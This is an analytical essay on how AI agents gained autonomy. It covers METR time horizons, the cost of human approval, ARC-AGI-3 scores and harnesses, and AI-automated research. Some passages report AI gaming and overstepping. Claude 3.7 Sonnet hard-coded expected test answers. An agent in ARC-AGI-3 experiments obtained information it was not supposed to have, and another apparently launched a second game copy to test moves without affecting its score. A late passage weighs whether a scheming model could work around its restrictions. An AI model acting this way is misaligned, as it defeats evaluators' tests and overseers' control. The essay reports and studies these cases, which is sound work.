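The commercial argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes are tolerable. The argument about intelligence depends on a very broad meaning of "action". Selecting which words in a sentence to attend to is a choice, but it isn't the pursuit of a goal in the world, and ordinary chatbots do it too. Developers can also let a system explore during training and then release it as an adviser. AlphaGo's self-play would have been just as valuable if the finished program had only recommended moves to a human player. So a tool can have many of the benefits Gwern describes, though not those that come from trying things in the world while doing the job.

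### Barak's objection

In his reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build useful agents and does not insist on keeping a person in the loop. But he argues that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data, such as text that people have already written.

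According to Barak, about 99.9% of the computation that went into GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was used to train a predictor of the next token. The rest produced a light adapter that made the predictor useful as a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which does the heavy lifting and has no goals of its own.

This describes the models of 2023 well, and it counts against Gwern's expectation that agency would be the source of intelligence. It is less reassuring about safety, because if the predictor holds nearly all the ability and adding the adapter takes little computation, anyone who has the predictor can easily make an agent. A small share of the computation can also greatly change what the system does, as happened over the next three years.

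### From loops to long tasks

The first popular attempts to turn chatbots into agents used existing models. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, carried out each action the model proposed, such as a web search, and fed the result back to it. Software like this, which gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns, is called a harness or scaffolding. By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each action, but it had a "continuous mode" that skipped approval. It often repeated the same steps without making progress, so these early experiments showed that it was easy to make a model act on its own but hard to make it do so competently.

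Developers then trained models to act as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, collects their announcements from 2025. In January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. The site, a companion to a book that warns of extinction from AI, attributes the move to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It also reports that, as a side effect, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, although neither users nor engineers wanted it to.

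METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, has the best-known measure of what followed. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time *t*:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance of success is one half, so *H* is the model's 50% time horizon.

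| METR's estimate from | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

The later time horizon figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test it. METR introduced harder tasks for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,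 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, as many people assume. Agents usually finish in much less time than the horizon. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Still, a typical task of several hours requires more than working through a long list of small chores. An agent might have to debug a system in which each repair reveals another fault, so it has to keep choosing its next step.

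The pace also bears on Barak's division of labour. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier update, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. The predictor may still account for most of an agent's ability, but developers add more than a minor adjustment to it.

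Customers paid for the results. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI is best known for its chatbot, so the difference suggests that agents have been the faster-growing business. But the figures cover whole companies that each sell both kinds of product, and Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Todd's estimate of the cost of the work is more direct evidence. It puts the cost of an agent doing a coding task at $0.30, when the same task would take a person an hour and cost $30.

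AI companies use their own agents heavily. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day, though this figure measures running time rather than discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that one researcher's agent bill reached $23,000 a day. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $5.75 million.

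### Where people still approve

Agents do much worse on the work companies give them. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a projection that converts general benchmark scores into METR's horizons. For the best models at the start of September, the projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison has weaknesses, and Naam responds to critics who suggest that some of the internal tasks were impossible.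 Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when firms will stop checking.

Adoption is uneven even inside OpenAI, where researchers' use of agents has grown faster than other teams'. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This division of work fits Drexler's expectation that leaders would delegate tactics and keep strategy, but it differs greatly from Karnofsky's tool, which would have left every action to a person.

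A simple calculation shows when a firm should stop approving. Suppose an agency makes small changes to its customers' websites, and an AI system prepares each change for $0.30. A developer who earns $30 an hour can review a change in ten minutes, which costs $5. A harmful mistake that gets through costs $1,000 on average, and the developer catches 80% of such mistakes in time to correct them at no extra cost. If *e* is the share of changes that contain a harmful mistake, the cost per change is

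with approval: 0.30 + 5 + 0.2 × 1,000*e* = 5.30 + 200*e*

without approval: 0.30 + 1,000*e*

The two are equal when 800*e* = 5, so *e* = 0.625%, or one mistake in every 160 changes. If mistakes are rarer than that, the agency saves money by letting the system act alone. Otherwise, it should keep the developer.

| If one assumption changes | Approval stops paying when mistakes are rarer than |
|---|---|
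| No change | 1 in 160 |
| Waiting for approval costs another $15 per change | 1 in 40 |
| The developer catches only 20% of mistakes | 1 in 40 |
| A mistake costs $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Customers bear half the cost of each mistake | 1 in 80 |

The second and third rows show Gwern's points about delay and declining skill. Either can make it worth dropping approval while the system still makes four times as many mistakes as in the original case. The last row shows the effect of other people's losses. If one change in 100 contains a harmful mistake, each review costs $5 and prevents $8 of damage, so it is worth doing. But the review saves the agency itself only $4, so the agency drops it.

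Published success rates cannot simply be used as *e*. Todd puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% reliability but only 1 hour for 80%, and even 80% seems far too low for a system that works unchecked. Many failures are harmless, though, because a test catches them and the agent tries again for a few cents. Failures also cluster by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can tell these groups apart will stop requiring approval for the first group and keep requiring it for the others, so autonomy can spread one kind of task at a time, long before an agent is reliable in general.

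### Autonomy without adaptability?

In software, commercial pressure overcame the idea that AI should only advise. Every leading developer built agents within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But software was an easy case, because a programmer can test code before using it and undo most mistakes, so *e* and the harm from an error are both unusually low. This history is much weaker evidence about medicine or law, where a mistake may be irreversible and somebody has to take responsibility for it.

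The pressure toward adaptability is harder to see in the record. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Companies could therefore have achieved much of the new autonomy by giving models practice in particular fields, which is roughly what the idea of mostly crystallized AI predicts.

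METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving on these tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after models had been clearly below it.

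Todd raises the possibility that agents are learning general skills of planning and correcting errors. If so, a system that can manage a task of several weeks should soon manage one of several months. A commenter on Todd's post doubts this, because a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks cannot necessarily lead a huge project for years. METR's debugging tasks are consistent with both views, because an agent has to respond to faults it did not expect, but those faults may resemble thousands of others from its training.

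Dropping approval creates some demand for adaptability. The developer in the example was the person most likely to notice a request unlike any before, and without that person the agency bears the consequences whenever the system gets an unfamiliar case wrong. It would therefore pay more for a system that could handle such cases. It could also teach the system to recognise them and pass them to a person, which may be cheaper and requires much less fluid intelligence. The demand for adaptability is therefore strongest where unfamiliar cases are common and look routine until something goes wrong.

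## ARC-AGI-3 and whether adaptability can be assembled

A company that wants AI to handle unfamiliar cases might be able to add a search procedure, a memory and some tools to an already skilled model, instead of waiting for a better training method. If this works in general, a period of automation without fluid intelligence could end quickly, because ordinary software engineering would supply the missing ability.

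### AlphaGo Zero's search loop

AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add to trained skill. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to learn Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the trained network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it always played the move it rated most probable. When the same network guided a search, with five seconds for each move, the rating was 5,185.

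On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. If every further 200 points triples the odds, a lead of 2,130 points gives odds of

3^(2,130/200) ≈ 120,000 to 1

The network alone would almost never beat the network with search. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the network's 3,055 points are crystallized intelligence and the 2,130 that search adds are fluid intelligence.

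The program tries out continuations from the current position, following moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move on the way there. In DeepMind's first training run, it did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. By then it had visited the good moves far more often than the bad ones, and it converted the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities, *p*.

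Training then made the network imitate its own search. The program played against itself and stored π for each position, along with the eventual result *z*, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training procedure adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small term that discourages extreme parameters. The first part penalises the network when its forecast of the result, *v*, is wrong. The second penalises it when its first guess differs from what the search concluded. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network something better to imitate.

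After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could do much of what had once required search without it. The raw network, playing without search, was rated at 3,055 points, just behind the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

However, this search relied on a perfect simulator. The program could compute the board after any move it considered because its makers had given it the rules of Go. In an unfamiliar situation, a system has to work out the rules before it can adapt. For example, a clerk with a strange insurance claim has no such simulator, and neither does a program that takes over the clerk's job.

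### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of 135 small video games, each with at least six levels. The board has 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

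*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In one, the player finds a way through a maze while disarming turrets. In the other, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan each run with its ghost in mind and use ghosts to hold switches open.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. It keeps these secret but has to send them to the companies' servers, so some could leak. The last 55 are for a competition, and hardly anyone has access to them.

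The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people who have never seen the game. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI takes, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing. Later levels count for more, and speed on the early ones can't make up for missing the rest. The amount of computing a system does doesn't affect its score, so the test measures only how much experience it needs.

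ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and had ten of them try each game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. ARC Prize can therefore say that humans solve 100% of the games, although many individuals fail many of them. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

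A made-up example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30 actions. The five finishers score 115%, 115%, 100%, 56% and 25%, and the other five score zero, so the average is 41%. The LessWrong user momom2 objected to ARC Prize's headline comparison between people and AI for this reason. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto claimed that humans "reliably score >90%", which is far above OpenAI's estimate for an ordinary tester. A model that scores 100% is therefore well above the average person at these games, and one that scores 40% is not far below.

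### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At the launch in March, the best result on the semi-private set was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The models had no tools and got only a short prompt telling them to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by the next generation of models, which scored no better. Their failures look very much like those of a system applying crystallized intelligence to problems its knowledge doesn't cover. The models kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. They often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, because the level happened to be forgiving. On the second level, it built on the same mistake and never recovered.

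Scores then rose very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test set and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Semi-private, standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private, standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private, standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private, standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private, provider's |
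| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Semi-private, harness not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Semi-private, harness not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Semi-private, harness not stated |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness uses the model maker's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores without saying which harness produced them. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the score from the provider's harness, so the later scores probably come from providers' harnesses too.

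### The harness and the model

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and blamed two features of the standard harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the model could see at most 42 boards, while some levels take people more than 300 actions.

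OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI already used these settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

Chollet accepted this distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are open to every customer, but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". By September ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra. The results for the two models allow a rough comparison between the effect of the harness and the effect of the model.

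| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

Better memory added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to that of Astra, which had little room left to improve. Memory helps when a model has learned something useful to store. But with the standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points, so most of the progress between July and September came from the model.

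The public and semi-private sets are not equally hard. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its April paper but calls them harder in its current testing policy. However, under that policy, ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets to agree within 15 points, and Sol and Astra were more than 60 points apart with similar settings.

Tools for writing and running code make a bigger difference than memory alone. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) ran OpenAI's models as coding agents on the public games. GPT-5.4 scored between 31% and 54%, compared with 0.2% on the semi-private set at launch. GPT-5.4 can't have learned much from the public games, because it was already on the leaderboard when ARC Prize released them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly with PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University, going from 0.5% on the semi-private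 set to 42.4% on the public one.

Fox and colleagues took PRO-LONG apart to see which pieces mattered. It records every action and every board in a log, which can run to 320,000 lines, and lets the model search the log with code. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as a basic coding agent without the log and 41.2% with it. The log was of little use by itself:

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score on the public games |
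|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search them for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

The biggest improvement came from letting the model run programs. A complete record helps only if the system can search it for specific information, such as which actions came just before the score changed.

More elaborate designs added much less. Rodionov compared four versions of the same agent. The simplest kept a written description of each game, while the other three wrote a program that simulated it. One of these was also prompted to simplify its program, and the most demanding also had to check the simulation against every board it had seen. With the same model and reasoning effort, the best and worst versions scored 5 to 14 points apart. Switching from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at the next setting up raised the average across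 all four versions from 34% to 73%. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the simplest version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Developers can assemble adaptability on these games. Sol scored 13% on the public games with the standard harness and more than 38% with a working memory, and it finished all of them once it could write code. But this would not work with every model, because the added parts rely on the model's existing ability to form a reasonable theory of what it sees. Each new generation of models has also needed less help.

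Two facts count against a stronger conclusion: Sol came out after the public games, so it may have learned about them in training, and a harness can contain its designers' knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. To make the same point, ARC Prize built a harness with as much human knowledge in it as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but that score reflects the builders' knowledge far more than the model's ability.

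Even a good combination can fail badly. In one run, Rodionov's most elaborate agent scored under 5% on a game it had completed perfectly with a weaker setting. In another run, excluded from the study because the computer restarted, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. It resembles the old failure, in which a model settles on a wrong theory and stops looking for others, but it now happens occasionally instead of nearly every time.

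### What Astra made for itself

Astra's results are harder to attribute to clever harness design. Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contained advice about the games or let the model run code, yet Astra developed its own shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of Astra's notes. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which square controlled which mechanism, or combined the turn number with the player's position and the direction it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

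With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now sees a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write code, Astra built tools for each game. In the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then a second to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the board. AlphaGo Zero could search ahead only because its makers had given it the rules of Go. Astra worked out the rules itself, turned them into a simulator and then searched the simulator. A system that can do this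 has fluid intelligence in the original sense, at least for games of this kind.

Cotton-Barratt's formula is hard to apply to these results because it requires a measurement with little thinking, and a long game gives a model many opportunities to think. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 99.9% at high reasoning effort and 96.7% with effort set to "none". Subtracting the second score from the first suggests that only about 3 points came from fluid intelligence. But the run at "none" cost $23,457 and the run at maximum effort cost $17,332, so turning the setting down evidently did not reduce total computing.

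The assembled system also lacks the second half of AlphaGo Zero's loop, which was training on what its search discovered. Astra's parameters do not change while it plays, so what it learns about a game lasts only as long as its notes. Keeping the notes helps. Fox and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.6 play NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, five times in a row. Its best result averaged 24.5% on a scale of progress through the game when it had the full log of its earlier attempts, compared with 13.5% without the log.

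A model can also learn from another model's notes. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi's company makes software for agents, so Bedi has a commercial interest in the result, and the manuals meant that Gemini was no longer facing unfamiliar games. But the result shows how an economy might use fluid intelligence sparingly, since an expensive model could work out a new task once and cheaper models could then follow its instructions.

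### The suspicion of practice

ARC-AGI-3 can measure adaptability only if the games are new to the model. Its designers believed that companies had trained models on tasks like those in the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Those tests encode each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colour code, yet the model translated the numbers into the right colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

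The paper also describes how a company could get a high score without much fluid intelligence. A model invents thousands or millions of tasks in the style of the test, attempts them and checks its answers, and the company trains it on the successful reasoning. DeepMind used essentially the same loop to train AlphaGo Zero, which was uncontroversial because the goal was to play Go well. ARC Prize calls it a shortcut here because its test is meant to measure what a system can do without practice.

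Claude Opus 5 raised this suspicion in July, when it nearly quadrupled the record. Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public and did not explain the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on a particular genre of puzzle would produce this pattern.

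Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak game might be an exception and that the common puzzle may not have tested novelty. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too, despite a much lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

The same doubt applies to the autumn scores. Within eleven weeks, three companies went from 30% or less to above 97% on a test they all knew about, as one would expect if they had all practised for it. But practice alone does not fully explain the scores. The semi-private games were meant to have little in common with the public ones, and Astra worked out their particular rules in fewer actions than most people needed. Astra at least learned from practice how to explore an unfamiliar game, which is a more general skill than knowing the answers. ARC-AGI-3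 cannot show whether that skill carries over to a hospital or a tax office.

### Whether the premise still holds

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalisation and a "step-function change", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format and closed-ended goals. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and an agent can trust a rule once it has tested it properly. A new employee rarely gets evidence this clean, because customers change their minds, colleagues misreport things, and the results of a decision may take months to arrive.

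NetHack gives some idea of how much this matters. The game is well known, but its dungeons vary and a good run can take more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues cite a public leaderboard where the best single attempt, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. Part of the shortfall comes from the leaderboard's harness, which shows the model only the last 16 observations and gives it no tools. In the researchers' own harness, the best of five attempts reached 40.8%, still far below the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

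The premise that capable AI would stay mostly crystallized no longer holds for the strongest models. *ARC-AGI-3* stated a version of this premise in April, when it said that models could automate any field where they had enough background knowledge and exact feedback, but that their reasoning remained tied to what they knew and highly efficient adaptation was "still well outside our reach". Less than five months later, a model adapted to ARC Prize's unseen games more efficiently than the typical tester who had finished them.

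A narrower premise may still be true, that today's best models can't learn a trade over months from sparse and unreliable feedback. The results show only that they can master a small, self-contained world in one sitting. If so, an economy that depends on longer learning would still need people for it. ARC-AGI-3 also didn't test the economic half of the conditional claim, that crystallized skill would be enough to automate most work, so Astra's score isn't evidence that most jobs require the abilities it showed.

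The safety half of the argument has weakened more. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argued that a scheming model would struggle because it has to reason about particular defences that its training never covered. ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to work out how an unfamiliar system responds, from few attempts and without instructions. An important difference is that a player who fails a level can try again, while a schemer's first mistake may expose it. But developers can no longer assume that a frontier model is too inflexible to find a way around its restrictions. Rodionov had to rebuild the testing software after an agent in earlier experiments obtained information it was not supposed to have. Another agent apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score.

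Many models in use are still far behind the leaders. ARC Prize gives these results for smaller, cheaper or openly available models from October and November:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |

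Inkling 2 Small does well on the older, static puzzles but very poorly on the interactive ones. Anthropic sells both Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which scores 97.7%, so a customer can choose either.

A firm has good reason to choose the less adaptable model for a high-volume job such as sorting invoices. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Few firms would pay Astra's price for routine cases. Much of the economy could therefore run on crystallized systems even though more adaptable ones exist, with an expensive model or a person handling the exceptions.

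This would differ from what the optimists described. They expected weak fluid intelligence to be a technical limit that no developer could remove at will, which would have restrained careless and malicious users along with everyone else. The limit is now partly a purchasing decision, because a firm can replace a cheap model with a stronger one whenever the price falls or a competitor gains an advantage. The firm may not need a stronger model, since the low scores in the table may partly reflect a bare harness. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 24% on the public games as an ordinary coding agent.

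## Automated AI research at Anthropic

The strongest models of late 2026 can master an unfamiliar game in one sitting, but they may still be unable to learn a trade over months. That weakness will last only until somebody invents a better way for machines to learn. AI companies now use their own models to speed up their research. AI research suits crystallized skill unusually well, because much of it consists of writing code and comparing test scores, and the companies deliberately train models to do it. If the automated research includes inventing adaptable general agents, the period of automation without them could be brief.

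Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on it, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's codebase by May, up from less than 10% before February 2025.

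### Two paths to more adaptable systems

The "mostly crystallized" post describes two ways this could continue. In the first, AI makes programmers much more productive but doesn't match the best researchers. Progress then depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power and on research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. METR's time horizon might reach a month while every company still has only the equivalent of a very good team of assistants, not a senior researcher. Such a company might eventually work ten times faster, but only after years of gruelling effort.

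On the second path, AI learns the principles of the field. The best human researchers understand these intuitively to some degree, but they can keep only a few things in mind at once and have poor intuitions about very high-dimensional spaces or minds unlike their own. A model without these limits could progress smoothly from being useful to outperforming every human researcher.

The author's best guess is that both paths lead to a new kind of AI that can scale to superhuman fluid intelligence. Better tools speed up the search even if people still direct it, so the first path produces the same result more slowly. Because resources and productivity are growing so fast, the author expects this to happen fairly soon either way. This assumes that the search will succeed. That seems reasonable, since people show that it is possible to learn from far fewer examples than language models use.

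The slower path is not clearly safer. The author expects the design of AI systems to change a great deal along the way, which could undermine existing safety methods. One commenter feared that a slowdown would push companies to try quite different designs, one of which would eventually bring a sudden jump in ability that safety researchers were not ready for.

### What faster coding does for research

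Suppose coding takes up half of research time and AI makes it eight times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so research speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

This is Amdahl's law again, with the rest of the researcher's job in place of the human overseer. The result depends heavily on the share of time that coding took up in the first place:

| Share of research time spent coding | Speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
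|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

The calculation assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In practice, researchers can change how they work. When code is cheap, someone might test ten ideas instead of spending the day deciding which one is best. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If β is the share of time that coding took before AI and *g* is the speed-up in coding per hour, a standard model gives

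research speed-up = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, code cannot replace anything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches *g*^β. With β at one half and coding eight times faster per hour, the possibilities vary widely:

| How easily code replaces other work | Time spent coding afterwards | Increase in code written | Research speed-up |
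|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 11% | 1.8 times | 1.8 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 50% | 8 times | 2.8 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 89% | 14 times | 4.5 |

So we can't infer much from coding speed alone. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code instead (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If code could not replace any other work, and writing it had taken half of researchers' time, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Since it grew by more than that, either researchers are using code in place of something else, or much of the new code is surplus.

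Kwa's estimate of researchers' overall speed-up, based on an eightfold increase in code, hardly depends on σ, provided the code is worth having. At σ = 0.5, researchers would shift time away from coding, so AI must have made them 23 times faster at it to produce that much code, and their overall speed-up is 2.75. At σ = 3, they would spend 95% of their time coding, so AI need only have made them 4.2 times faster at it, and their overall speed-up is 3.07.

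The estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's range to 2.3–2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI, and a correction of that size brings the estimate to about 2. People at METR also use AI to generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

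Kwa settled on about 2.5, and some colleagues disagreed. Suppose AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of what it writes is nearly worthless. The real increase in code is then 8/(1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times. If σ is 1, the researcher's speed-up is only √2.7, or about 1.6.

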